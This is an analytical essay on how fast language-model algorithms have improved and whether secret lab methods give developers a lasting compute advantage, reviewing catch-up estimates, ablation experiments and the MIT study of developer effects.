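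For the same reason, researchers disagree about whether to count distilled models. Ho and colleagues excluded them from their main 2025 estimate because they wanted to know what the final training run contributes. MIRI included them, reasoning that later developers will have earlier models to learn from. The choice seems to have a modest effect, since the estimated rate was about 5x instead of 6x when Ho and colleagues put distilled models back into their equation.

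If the first model to reach a capability level is inefficient, the estimated catch-up rate can be far too high. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in MIRI's data to reach 45 points on the index. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less estimated compute. Algorithms had not improved that much in a week, but the line fitted to that level gave a rate of about 30,000x a year. Grok 4 and GPT-5 give an even higher rate. They performed similarly, but GPT-5 came out a month later and used about a fifth of the compute, which would compound to a more than 200-million-fold improvement in a year.

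One commenter on MIRI's analysis argued that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model had produced the 60x figure. Many people believe the developers of both models made up for poor efficiency with a great deal of compute. When MIRI repeated the calculation without the two models, the weighted average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The commenter withdrew the claim, but thought the fall in the average was significant and probably due to Grok 3 alone. MIRI also noted that the levels of 30, 35 and 40 points, which involved neither model, gave rates of 16x to 26x.

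The commenter also objected that a method whose results range from about 2x to tens of thousands is unreliable whatever the average. MIRI accepted that no particular number deserved confidence but replied that even the lower results were mostly above 3x. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. MIRI forecast that a year later a developer could roughly match its performance with a twentieth of that compute, and the commenter forecast a thirteenth. The commenter thought that scores on the index would exaggerate real progress, but agreed that 3x was too low for catching up. The median of 16x summarizes MIRI's data better than the 60x in the title, which a few extreme lines influence too much.

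Missing data on proprietary models could make an estimated catch-up rate too high or too low. OpenAI's o1 would have reached Grok 3's level earlier, plausibly with less compute, but MIRI had no good estimate of its compute. Including o1 would have made the line at that level start lower and fall less steeply. But the commenter expected the missing models to make the overall rate too low.

The 2024 estimate excluded post-training, so it misses part of software progress. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models alone brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests. The newer estimates include some of the effect of post-training on scores but little of its compute, which makes recent models appear to have needed less compute than they did. MIRI believed that post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority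 of the models it studied, though not for Grok 4. Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, which can offset part of what a developer saves in training.

Developers may also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. To check for this, Ho and colleagues used their 2025 data to compare nine recent benchmarks for which leading companies publish results against ten for which they do not. Models were 0.12 units more capable on the first group, equal to two or three months of frontier progress, but a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance. This comparison would detect training aimed at the benchmarks companies report, but would be much less likely to detect training aimed at the general kind of puzzle found in both groups.

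### Whitfill's objection

In the 2024 equation, software quality depends only on the date. This implies that every developer that trained a model in 2023 had equally good methods, which is plainly untrue. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that this is a problem because developers can test their methods in small experiments before deciding how much data and compute to use. If those decisions depend on how good the methods turn out to be, the equation will mix the effect of methods with the effect of scale.

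The error can go either way. If the developers with the best methods also train on the most data, the equation will attribute the benefit of both to the data, and its estimated rate of software progress will be too low. If instead a developer with excellent methods takes the lead with a modest amount of data and stops there, while a weaker rival uses far more to keep up, data will seem less useful than it is, and the estimated rate will be too high.

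In simulations that used the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, Whitfill set true progress at 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when better methods tended to be paired with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they tended to be paired with less (−0.5). He cautioned that the exact numbers depend on how much he assumed developers' methods vary.

Experiments that hold the methods fixed suggest that the 2024 study underestimated the benefit of extra data. They put the exponent that describes this benefit at about 0.37, while the study estimated about 0.04. The study divides a yearly improvement by this exponent to get its rate of progress, so an exponent nine times too small makes the exponential growth rate nine times too high. Correcting the exponent would reduce 2.7x a year to about 1.12x. Whitfill called this a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ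 for many other reasons. The 2024 researchers attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data.

A rate of 1.12x a year is hard to believe for software progress as a whole, since it would amount to less than a doubling over five years. Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b implies 2x to 5x a year, but part of that gain came from better data, and perhaps from distillation and training aimed at benchmarks, so it does not refute Whitfill. But his correction falls outside even the wider published interval of 1.5x to 64x, which suggests the interval leaves out much of the uncertainty about the equation itself. Ho called the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

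The 2025 method partly avoids the problem by estimating k within families of models that share the same methods, but it relies on few such families. Epoch AI lists a later estimate by Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker as 3x a year, with an interval of 2x to 40x.

Mertens and colleagues instead allowed for differences between developers. They estimated that shared algorithmic improvements raised compute efficiency by 7.5x over the period they studied, while the compute developers needed for the same capability varied by up to 61x. If developers differ by anywhere near that much, an equation that gives them all the same software quality omits one of the largest sources of variation in its data.

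### From a yearly rate to an advantage

All these estimates count published and unpublished progress together. They show how fast an advantage could grow if one developer had the improvements to itself. The size of the advantage also depends on how long the exclusivity lasts and how many of the improvements rivals find independently.

Six months of completely exclusive progress would give a compute multiplier of 1.7 at 3x a year and 3.2 at 10x a year. Reaching Aschenbrenner's lower figure of 10x would take about two years of exclusive progress at 3x a year, or one year at Ho's rate of 10x. If rivals independently found half of the improvements, measured on a logarithmic scale, a year of progress at 10x would leave the leader with a multiplier of only 3.2.

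A catch-up rate of 16x means that a developer can match a model about a year after its release with a sixteenth of the original compute, partly by learning from the leader's outputs. A high rate is therefore evidence that a lead in capability shrinks quickly. Catch-up rates such as MIRI's 60x do not measure the value of a year of secrets, so they do not belong in this calculation.

The data also come disproportionately from developers that disclose enough for outsiders to estimate their compute. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was among the most efficient models in MIRI's data, and the 2025 paper took its values of k entirely from Meta's open-weight models. Much of the measured progress was therefore in models whose developers published a good deal about them, though some of those developers may have trained on the outputs of closed models. If OpenAI or Anthropic improved its private methods faster than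 these developers improved theirs, the estimates would largely not reflect it.

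## Experiments that add and remove single innovations

Comparing past models doesn't reveal which methods produced the gains, because each new model differs from the last in many ways at once. To isolate a method, researchers train two models that differ only in that method and compare how much compute each needs. These ablation experiments don't require guessing about a company's hidden training runs. But researchers can only test methods they know about, so the results measure the value of published ideas.

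### One change at a time

Gundlach and colleagues changed one component at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They retuned the size of the training steps for each variant and measured how much compute it needed to reach a fixed prediction error on text it had not seen. They set the target error high enough that every variant could reach it. A standard Transformer reaches it with about 10¹⁵ operations.

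The gains were small, and none would reach the size of a medium discovery in Amodei's terms. Rescaling the network's internal values before each attention step instead of after it gave the largest, 1.87x. AdamW, now a standard training procedure, gave 1.67x over the simpler stochastic gradient descent. Rotary position encoding, a newer way of tracking word order, gave 1.44x over the original method, and a newer activation function (the simple formula each unit of the network applies to its input) gave 1.17x. The schedule for shrinking the size of the training steps made less than 5% difference.

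The combined gains were also smaller than the product of the separate ones. When the researchers reverted four components together to recreate an early Transformer, they found the modern version 1.33 times as efficient as the early one, while multiplying the separate results predicted 3.55 times. For the whole path from an LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplication predicted 21.7x and the experiment gave 7.9x. These measurements are rough, since reading the gains from individual training runs instead of fitted curves changes them to 2.7x and 5.9x, but both are still below the predictions.

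Gundlach and colleagues suggest that components of the same generation work well together. A modern car with a Model T engine might run worse than a Model T did, so a test that swapped only the engine would exaggerate how much engines had improved. The same problem affects estimates of what a laboratory's secrets are worth. Eight discoveries of 1.2x each would equal a year of progress at Amodei's rate if their gains multiplied fully, but they would give only about 2.7x if they overlapped as much as the changes between the LSTM and the modern Transformer did.

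### Gains that grow with compute

These experiments left most of the historical progress unexplained. Multiplying the measured 7.9x by published estimates for mixture of experts (2x), better datasets (3x) and better tokenizers (1.6x) gives about 76x. Ho and colleagues had estimated the total for 2012 to 2023 at 22,000x. Gundlach and colleagues suspected that the rest came from methods that become more valuable as training runs grow.

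To test this, the researchers trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, tuning the learning rate separately for each model size. The final experiments took three days on eight chips.

The compute multiplier can be read from a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis and prediction error on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. (The error excludes the part that no model could remove, since text is never fully predictable.) Models of different sizes trained with one method fall along a roughly straight line that slopes downwards. A second method gives a second line, and the horizontal distance between the two lines at a given error is the compute multiplier. If the lines are parallel, the multiplier is the same at every scale. If the new method's line is steeper, the multiplier grows with compute. The lines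 may also cross, in which case the new method does worse than the old one in small experiments and better in large ones.

Ten times as much compute cut the remaining error by about 19% for a Transformer and 14% for an LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an error of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. At these rates, the Transformer's advantage becomes about 2.4 times larger with each tenfold increase in its compute. Error fell at almost the same rate for the early and modern Transformers, so the component changes since 2017 seem to reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at any scale.

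Gundlach and colleagues identified a second scale-dependent gain, in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. In 2022 DeepMind researchers, whose demonstration model was called Chinchilla, found that the model and the text should grow about equally. Other laboratories may already have known this privately. Gundlach's team used DeepMind's equation for prediction error to calculate how much compute the correction saves, without training any models. The correction was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute at 2023 levels, and less than 10 times as much across much of the range that developers use.

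They then extended all these results to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model of 2023. There, the best recipe was 3,360 times as efficient as an LSTM. The change from LSTMs to Transformers contributed 352x and the Chinchilla correction 3.7x. The remaining 2.6x came from the component changes since 2017 and mixture of experts. Because these factors multiply, each one's share of the progress depends on its logarithm:

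log₁₀(352 × 3.7) ÷ log₁₀(3,360) = 3.11 ÷ 3.53 ≈ 88%

The Transformer alone accounts for 72%. Ho and colleagues, using data on past models, had estimated its gain at 7x, or about 20% of all algorithmic progress, but warned that this could be too low if the Transformer had made it easier to use more compute productively. Much of the disagreement is about whether to credit the Transformer with gains that appeared only as models grew.

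A scale-dependent method helps developers with the most compute most. Based on the slopes above, a company that trains with 100 times as much compute as a rival gets a multiplier from the Transformer about six times as large. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a very small training run of 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have improved only about 20x over the period, less than the 32x they credit to hardware over ten years.

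Scale-dependence partly reverses the usual pattern, in which the weakest rivals gain most from a leak. A university that learned a scale-dependent secret might get almost nothing from it, while a company or state with a large cluster could get nearly its full value. A developer can also gain more from scale-dependent methods it already has by adding compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the importance of such methods as moderate evidence that attempts to limit algorithmic progress will fail unless they also limit compute.

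### Small-scale tests of the same distinction

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) is the study behind Josephson's 3.5x figure. It calls a method compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears at large scale and compute-independent if it helps about equally at any scale. The compute-dependent methods had gains, estimated from published results, of 20x to 50x for the Transformer, 7x to 11x for mixture of experts, and 4.8x to 7x for sparse attention, in which the model looks back at only some of the earlier tokens. The compute-independent methods had smaller gains, about 1.7x each for rotary encoding and layer normalization (another way of rescaling a network's internal values).

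They then trained models based on GPT-2 at two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and compared each technique with a plain baseline. A figure below 1 means the technique made training less efficient.

| Technique | Class | 50 million | 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | Dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |
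| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| FlashAttention (saves time) | Independent | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| The last three together | Independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |

The two compute-dependent techniques behaved as the theory predicts, as far as this experiment could test it. They hurt the smaller model and had little net effect on the larger one, but neither model was big enough to show a benefit. The compute-independent results fit less well, because the combined gain fell by about half when the model doubled in size. The short training runs may explain this, since Sanderson and colleagues stopped after 50,000 steps and a full run of the larger model would take about 600,000. If the decline is real, gains that a small research group can confirm may shrink in frontier models.

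The two studies' estimates of the training gain from mixture of experts differ by a factor of at least three. Gundlach and colleagues estimated 2x or less, mainly from comparisons at equal compute. Sanderson and colleagues preferred 7x, a speedup that Google researchers reported over an ordinary model with the same compute per token. The higher estimate of 11x comes from dividing the 30.8 million chip-hours Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1 model by the 2.8 million DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3. As Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge, those models differed in much besides mixture of experts, so the 11x mostly reflects the combined effect of all their differences. DeepSeek's own earlier comparison, in which a mixture-of-experts model performed about as well as a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 40% of the compute, implies 2.5x.

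### What it cost to develop the innovations

A secret gives a lab an advantage for longer if rivals would struggle to rediscover it, and one possible obstacle is the compute they would need. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the operations used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it, and recorded the hardware where he could.

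The Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips, a twenty-thousandth of the compute Meta later used to train its 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The scaling experiments behind Chinchilla took about 10²³. Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead, took the most, at 3.9 × 10²³. Nine innovations took a negligible number of operations, because most of them only reorganised calculations and researchers could check them without training whole models. Some of them still required hundreds of chips to test.

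About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Barnett concluded that export controls were unlikely to slow rival countries' algorithmic progress, because those countries already had enough hardware for this kind of research. However, the compute used to develop new methods has been growing about 2.5x a year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take around 10²⁴ operations, which few universities could afford.

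These figures are lower bounds on the compute that researchers used. Barnett counted the experiments they reported, but not failed experiments or later tests at larger scale. He also left out closed models, whose developers may have found methods that need much larger experiments. But researchers with less compute could probably have developed many of the same methods.

Discovering a scale-dependent method doesn't always take a lot of compute. The Transformer matched older systems with 20 to 50 times less compute on the translation tests in its original paper, so eight chips were enough to show its promise. The Chinchilla correction was much harder to find. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by Steven Byrnes, suggests that finding it took so long because the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and because exposing it required many large runs.

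Researchers disagree about how many future discoveries will resemble the Transformer and how many will resemble Chinchilla. Tom Davidson has argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer of the world's training runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies that leading laboratories now count an experiment on hundreds of H100s as small, and that an experiment of that size can reveal many scale-dependent effects.

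### The largest measured gains are public

The Transformer and Chinchilla scaling explain most of the reconstructed progress, and both are published, so any developer can use them. The smaller published methods together gave a few-fold gain. This evidence suggests that the progress of frontier models up to 2023 rested mainly on public ideas and the compute needed to benefit from them.

But Gundlach and colleagues deliberately stopped at the first half of 2023, just as the leading laboratories were ceasing to publish. Nearly all the ideas from that period were published, which partly explains why the largest ones are public. Barnett's catalogue covers 36 methods published up to the end of 2024, of which he classes 29 as coming from industry and seven as academic. If companies had kept those 29 to themselves, their own models might have been just as good, but the public recipe would have been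 much worse.

The reconstruction also fell short of the 22,000x estimate by a factor of about 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection, tokenizers, many small innovations and errors in their own extrapolation could explain the gap. Unpublished methods might account for some of it, but the gap doesn't show how much they contributed, and the 22,000x estimate came from models whose developers had disclosed enough for outsiders to include them.

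Even a correct account of the past would be of little use for estimating the gap between two laboratories today. Every frontier developer uses Transformers, so the Transformer, the largest multiplier in the data, gives none of them an advantage over the others.

### How far to trust the reconstruction

The 3,360x total is extrapolated from experiments that reached only about 10¹⁷ operations to a scale of 1.3 × 10²², five orders of magnitude larger, so small errors in the slopes produce large errors in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. Without fixing those results, it ranged from 17x to 2.16 million. In every version the Transformer and Chinchilla accounted for most of the total, so the split between large and small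 innovations is more reliable than the 3,360x figure.

The slope of the LSTM line may also be wrong because researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. With better settings, an LSTM might improve faster with compute, which would reduce the Transformer's share.

The experiments could also have undervalued some of the smaller methods. Every model had a context length of only 128 tokens, and the researchers expect the benefit of rotary encoding to depend on that length. Experiments on such short passages would also miss the benefit of methods for handling long documents, such as the memory-saving kinds of attention in DeepSeek's models. Byrnes argues that these methods were probably very important, though he could not quantify their effect.

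Byrnes relied heavily on these experiments to estimate that learning algorithms had contributed less than 10x since 2018. He allowed up to 3x for mixture of experts, less than 1.5x for five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues had examined, and 2x for tricks they had left out. He also thought that Amodei's fourfold yearly rate, continued over several years, required some double counting. In his example, a company buys more chips, and communication between them reduces the usable share of their capacity from 60% to 40%. When engineers restore it to 60%, the company might call this a 1.5x multiplier, although it has already counted the extra chips as compute.

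One reply, drafted largely with an AI model, objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested six innovations when the field had produced more than 40. It listed methods from DeepSeek's models and from Kimi K2, another Chinese open-weight model. They include a much finer-grained mixture of experts, in which the model uses eight of 256 small experts for each token, and Muon, a training procedure that the commenter estimated was worth about 2x on its own. Many of these methods are published, so they weaken the claim that algorithms have improved little, but they don't show that secrets matter more. One of the researchers behind the experiments answered that such methods were important but came after the period they had set out to explain.

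The same commenter collected figures on how much of their chips' theoretical speed developers achieve. The share was 30% on a single chip in 2019 and between 38% and 55% in large runs since then. This supports Byrnes's view that much engineering work only keeps efficiency from falling as clusters grow. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* now includes this point.

Another commenter doubted that the 2024 estimate of an eight-month halving time was an artefact of the Transformer's growing advantage. The data include many models from after 2018, trained at different dates and with different amounts of compute, so the method could separate better algorithms from larger scale. The commenter conceded that the results are very noisy. Byrnes replied that he wasn't accusing anyone of a mistake, but warning that readers could easily misunderstand the figure.

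None of the experiments tested better data or post-training, which may be where much of the recent progress lies. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison of web datasets in which most of the older datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other in training efficiency, while the creators of a new dataset claimed a tenfold gain. A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that reinforcement learning, a post-training method, should count as an efficiency gain because it can let a small model match a much larger one trained without it. By Byrnes's definition, it is a separate kind of progress. Either way, an experiment that measures only how well a model predicts ordinary text would miss most of the benefit.

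One comparison from the same discussion suggests how large a developer's unpublished advantages could be. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched two families of openly released models from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. It used about a tenth of the compute, even though its developers had followed Kaplan's less efficient advice on model size. The commenter who made the comparison found no method in DeepMind's paper that obviously explained the difference, and mostly declined to speculate. Byrnes thought the data might explain it, since DeepMind had about 2.1 terabytes of books to train on and the two later families had about 0.1, but he considered better-tuned settings or secret methods equally possible. If the books were responsible, rivals could have read what DeepMind did and still been unable to copy it.

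## Comparing developers at equal compute: the MIT "secret sauce" study

Gopher's advantage over two later families of models could reflect some peculiarity of those few models. Mertens and colleagues at MIT made the same kind of comparison with 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much better each model scored than its training compute and release date would predict. When a company's models consistently beat the prediction, the team credited the company with "secret sauce". They used the term broadly, for any lasting difference between developers that compute and release date don't explain.

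### The equation

Most of the data came from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Until March 2025, Hugging Face tested thousands of these models under uniform conditions. Mertens and colleagues added closed models from other sources. They measured capability mainly by MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, and adjusted the scores for lucky guesses. They used the standard formula to calculate training compute from parameter and token counts, and collected the token counts by hand from developers' papers and web pages.

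Nobody can score above 100%, so a model that already gets 90% of the answers right has less room to improve than one that gets 50%. To allow for this, the researchers converted each score y into log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), which equal 0 for a score of 50%, 1.4 for 80% and 2.2 for 90%. They then fitted this equation:

log-odds = β₀ + β × log₁₀(compute) + δ + ν + ε

β₀ is a constant, and β is the gain from ten times as much compute. δ is the average gain that all developers share in the period when the model came out, and there are three such periods. ν is the developer effect. ε is whatever remains, which belongs to the individual model. Ten main developers have their own ν, and the rest fall into groups of small, medium and large developers. The small ones serve as the reference, so their effect is zero.

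β came out at 0.789. Ten times as much compute therefore raises a score of 30% to about 49%, or a score of 80% to about 90%. To turn any other effect into a compute multiplier, the researchers calculated how much extra compute would have produced the same gain:

M = 10^(effect / 0.789)

Microsoft's effect of 1.407 gives a multiplier of about 60, and DeepSeek's effect of 0.282 gives 2.3. Small errors in β cause large errors in the multiplier because the effect is divided by β in an exponent. If Microsoft's effect stayed the same, raising β by its standard error of 0.192 would reduce Microsoft's multiplier to 27, and lowering β by the same amount would increase it to 227.

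### Scale at the frontier

To estimate how much of the variation in scores each factor explained, Mertens and colleagues added compute, date and developer to the equation in every possible order and averaged how much each one improved the fit. Across all 809 models, compute accounted for 32% of the variation and developer effects for about 14%, while 47% remained unexplained. Among the 122 models from the ten main developers, compute accounted for 45%. Developer effects reached 34% in one of the smaller samples.

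Shared progress amounted to a 7.5x multiplier between the first period (ending in September 2023) and the last (beginning in July 2024). The middles of those periods are roughly twenty months apart, so this is about 3.4x a year, in line with the lower estimates from past models. Oddly, the equation gives a multiplier of 7.8 for the middle period, so all of the shared progress seems to have happened by the first half of 2024. Either progress then paused or the data are too noisy to date it.

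The researchers then compared the best-scoring model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best-scoring model of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30% to 85%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute grew about 5,000-fold and contributed +2.9, more than the whole gain. Shared progress contributed +0.7, and the difference between OpenAI's and Meta's developer effects contributed +0.3. The remaining −1.3 came from the individual models, because GPT-4.5 scored lower than expected from OpenAI's other models and Llama 2 70B scored higher than expected from Meta's. Mertens and colleagues concluded that no company or country is likely to keep a lead without superior access to compute.

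The MIT study attributes 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a short introduction to the study from the researchers' own group, puts compute's share at 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. The 77% and 88% figures can both be reproduced by measuring from a baseline of about 10¹⁸ operations, a tiny training run near the bottom of the range in the data. The 88% is therefore compute's share of GPT-4.5's improvement over a toy model, and does little to explain why one large developer is ahead of another.

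### Why efficiency matters more below the frontier

Mertens and colleagues found a different pattern when they fixed the target score. They looked for the model from a main developer that reached 15% on MMLU-Pro with the least compute. In early 2023 it was Google's Flan-UL2, with 10²³·¹ operations. Later it was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, with 10²¹·⁴, a fiftieth as much. Using less compute lowered Minitron's score by 1.4 in log-odds, but better methods made up for it. Shared progress added 0.7, and Nvidia's developer effect was 0.8 higher than Google's. When the researchers included small developers, the compute needed for this score fell by a factor of almost 8,000.

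Developers' goals explain part of the contrast. A company that aims for the highest possible score uses every efficiency gain and then adds as much compute as it can afford, so its compute grows much more than its efficiency. A company that aims to reach a known score cheaply holds performance steady, so it can improve only efficiency. Experiments on small models also cost less, so a team can try many more ideas. The study found a weak tendency for developers of smaller models to be more efficient, but it was not statistically significant.

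The researchers' choice of models adds to the contrast. The best-scoring model in a period is likely to be one of the largest, while the smallest model above a threshold is likely to be exceptionally efficient or to have an underestimated compute figure. The 8,000-fold fall compares extreme cases from hundreds of models, so it is the figure most vulnerable to errors in the compute estimates.

The calculation can also leave out compute that small models benefit from. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by removing parts of a model with 15 billion parameters and training the remainder on 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. The formula gives almost exactly the study's figure when applied to those 94 billion tokens. But Nvidia had trained the original on about 8 trillion tokens, which took roughly 300 times as much compute as the later training and several times as much as Flan-UL2. The 50-fold saving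 is therefore available to a company that already has the larger model, but not to one starting from nothing.

### How much of a developer effect is secret

The developer effects differ widely. The table converts each into a multiplier over small developers, with an approximate range that assumes β is exactly 0.789. The last column compares each company with Meta, using a separate regression on the 61 models from main developers with above-median compute.

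| Developer | Effect (standard error) | Multiplier over small developers | Approximate 95% range | Multiplier over Meta, large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 (0.070) | 61x | 41x–92x | 1/22,000 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 (0.086) | 60x | 37x–99x | 9.5x |
| 01.AI | 1.071 (0.159) | 23x | 9x–57x | 4.2x |
| xAI | 0.890 (0.745) | 13x | 0.2x–950x | 52x |
| OpenAI | 0.805 (0.692) | 10x | 0.2x–550x | 31x |
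| Anthropic | 0.740 (0.663) | 9x | 0.2x–380x | 18x |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 (0.198) | 7x | 2x–22x | 1.3x |
| Google | 0.627 (0.198) | 6x | 2x–19x | 7.9x |
| Meta | 0.535 (0.278) | 5x | 1x–23x | 1x |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 (0.224) | 2.3x | 0.6x–8x | 7.4x |

In the full sample, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese company 01.AI have the largest effects, and all three released the weights of many of their models. If unpublished methods were the main cause of these effects, the most secretive companies should rank highest instead. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are in the middle, with standard errors so large that any of them could be no more efficient than a small developer.

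Microsoft and Nvidia have also described their small models in some detail. Nvidia published how it made the Minitron models and which shortcuts worked. Microsoft's technical reports on its small Phi models explain the central idea of training on carefully filtered web pages and textbook-like material written by larger models. Microsoft did not release that material, so a rival could learn the approach but would need a good larger model to create its own data. Phi's compute total doesn't include the compute that went into the larger model.

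Such training may also suit MMLU-Pro in particular, because the benchmark consists of exam questions, and a model trained on textbooks should do better on those than on less academic tasks. Part of Microsoft's 60x may therefore be specific to the benchmark. Microsoft has since become more open about its larger models as well. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, describes a 109-page technical report on Microsoft's reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 as a break with the industry's recent secrecy. That report came too late to affect the study's data.

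The comparison with small developers is also hard to interpret. The researchers found token counts for 211 base models, which underlie 770 models on the leaderboard, and they assigned each adapted model the compute of its base model. Many of the "small developers" are therefore probably people who fine-tuned a model from Meta, Alibaba or another large company. If so, the multiplier over small developers partly compares a company with amateur versions of other companies' models, and doesn't show what a small developer would achieve by training its own model.

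A developer effect is also a single number for the whole period. If a company had an important method to itself for six months, its models from those months would beat the company's average, and the gain would end up in ε, the unexplained part. Mertens and colleagues list such temporary innovations among the possible causes of ε, which is large. Within the same company, and after allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some of this variation must be noise from wrong compute figures or from models built for special purposes. But some could also come from short-lived secrets, the kind that several laboratories would most plausibly have had.

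### OpenAI against Meta

Comparing OpenAI with Meta gives a closer estimate of the value of unpublished methods, because OpenAI stopped describing its training in 2023, while Meta published detailed accounts of its Llama models. The gap between their developer effects in the full sample is 0.805 − 0.535 = 0.27, which gives a multiplier of 10^(0.27 / 0.789), or about 2.2.

This estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% range depends on how the errors in the two effects are correlated, which the published table doesn't report. If the errors are independent, the range runs from 0.03x to about 160x. If they are perfectly positively correlated, which gives the narrowest possible range, it still runs from 0.2x to 23x. The full sample is consistent with OpenAI being several times more efficient than Meta, and also with OpenAI being less efficient.

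The results differ when the regression covers only large models. xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic then have the three largest effects, and OpenAI's multiplier over Meta is 31x. This fits the idea that secretive companies have better methods where it matters most, but the 31x figure is fragile. β is only 0.467 among large models, which means extra compute raises scores less, so the same gap in scores converts into a larger multiplier. With the full-sample β, the gap would give 7.7x. The range for the 31x figure also includes no advantage if the errors are independent, though not if they are strongly correlated.

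Nvidia's figure in the last column shows why these multipliers can't be taken literally. Nvidia ranks first in the full sample, yet the large-model regression implies that Meta uses compute about 22,000 times as efficiently as Nvidia. No difference in methods could plausibly be that large. With 61 models spread over ten developers, one or two unusual models can shift a company's estimate substantially, and the low β then magnifies the error.

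OpenAI plausibly had some advantage over a developer that published its recipe, probably a few-fold, but this study can't rule out no advantage or one of 20x. It also doesn't show how much of that advantage came from secret methods rather than from better data or more skilled engineers.

### The compute figures for closed models

Mertens and colleagues took figures for the size and training data of closed models from the *Models Table*, a catalogue of several hundred language models maintained by LifeArchitect.ai. They acknowledged that these figures were estimates and accepted the possible error in order to include the leading models. If an estimate overstates a company's compute, the company looks less efficient than it is.

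One source of error is how the study handles mixture-of-experts models. The formula for training compute should count only the parameters used for each token, but the *Models Table* lists the total. DeepSeek has disclosed the numbers needed to measure the effect for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, uses about 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting every parameter gives the study's figure of 10²⁵·⁸ operations, which is 18 times the roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations obtained by counting only the active ones.

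This probably explains why DeepSeek, widely admired for its efficiency, comes last in the table. It also affects the study's conclusion about scale. As a check, the researchers repeated their frontier analysis without the *Models Table* estimates, using DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4.5 as the best recent model. Growth in compute again made the largest positive contribution, +1.5 in log-odds. (The printed total doesn't match the sum of the contributions.) But with DeepSeek's actual compute, the growth since Llama 2 70B is only about fourfold and contributes about +0.5, roughly a quarter of the gain in score. Most of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3 therefore came from better methods and data. DeepSeek published many of those methods, so they are evidence of its efficiency but not of secret insights.

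The study's estimate for GPT-4.5 has a similar problem. It is 10²⁷·⁶ operations, or about 4 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok-3, released the same month, as the first model above 10²⁶ and estimates it at 4.6 × 10²⁶, almost nine times lower. In its work on OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Even the largest cluster, running for the longest time at the chips' full theoretical speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would have performed only 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations. At the 30 to 55% of full speed that developers usually reach, the range is about 10²⁶ to 8 × 10²⁶.

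If GPT-4.5 took 8 × 10²⁶ operations, and the rest of the regression stayed the same, compute would account for about 82% of its performance instead of 88%. With Epoch AI's own estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵, the share would be 72%, and compute would have grown about 80-fold since Llama 2 70B instead of 5,000-fold. Compute would still explain most of the performance in both cases. But much of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency would disappear, and the results would no longer firmly support the conclusion that frontier models are becoming more dependent on compute.

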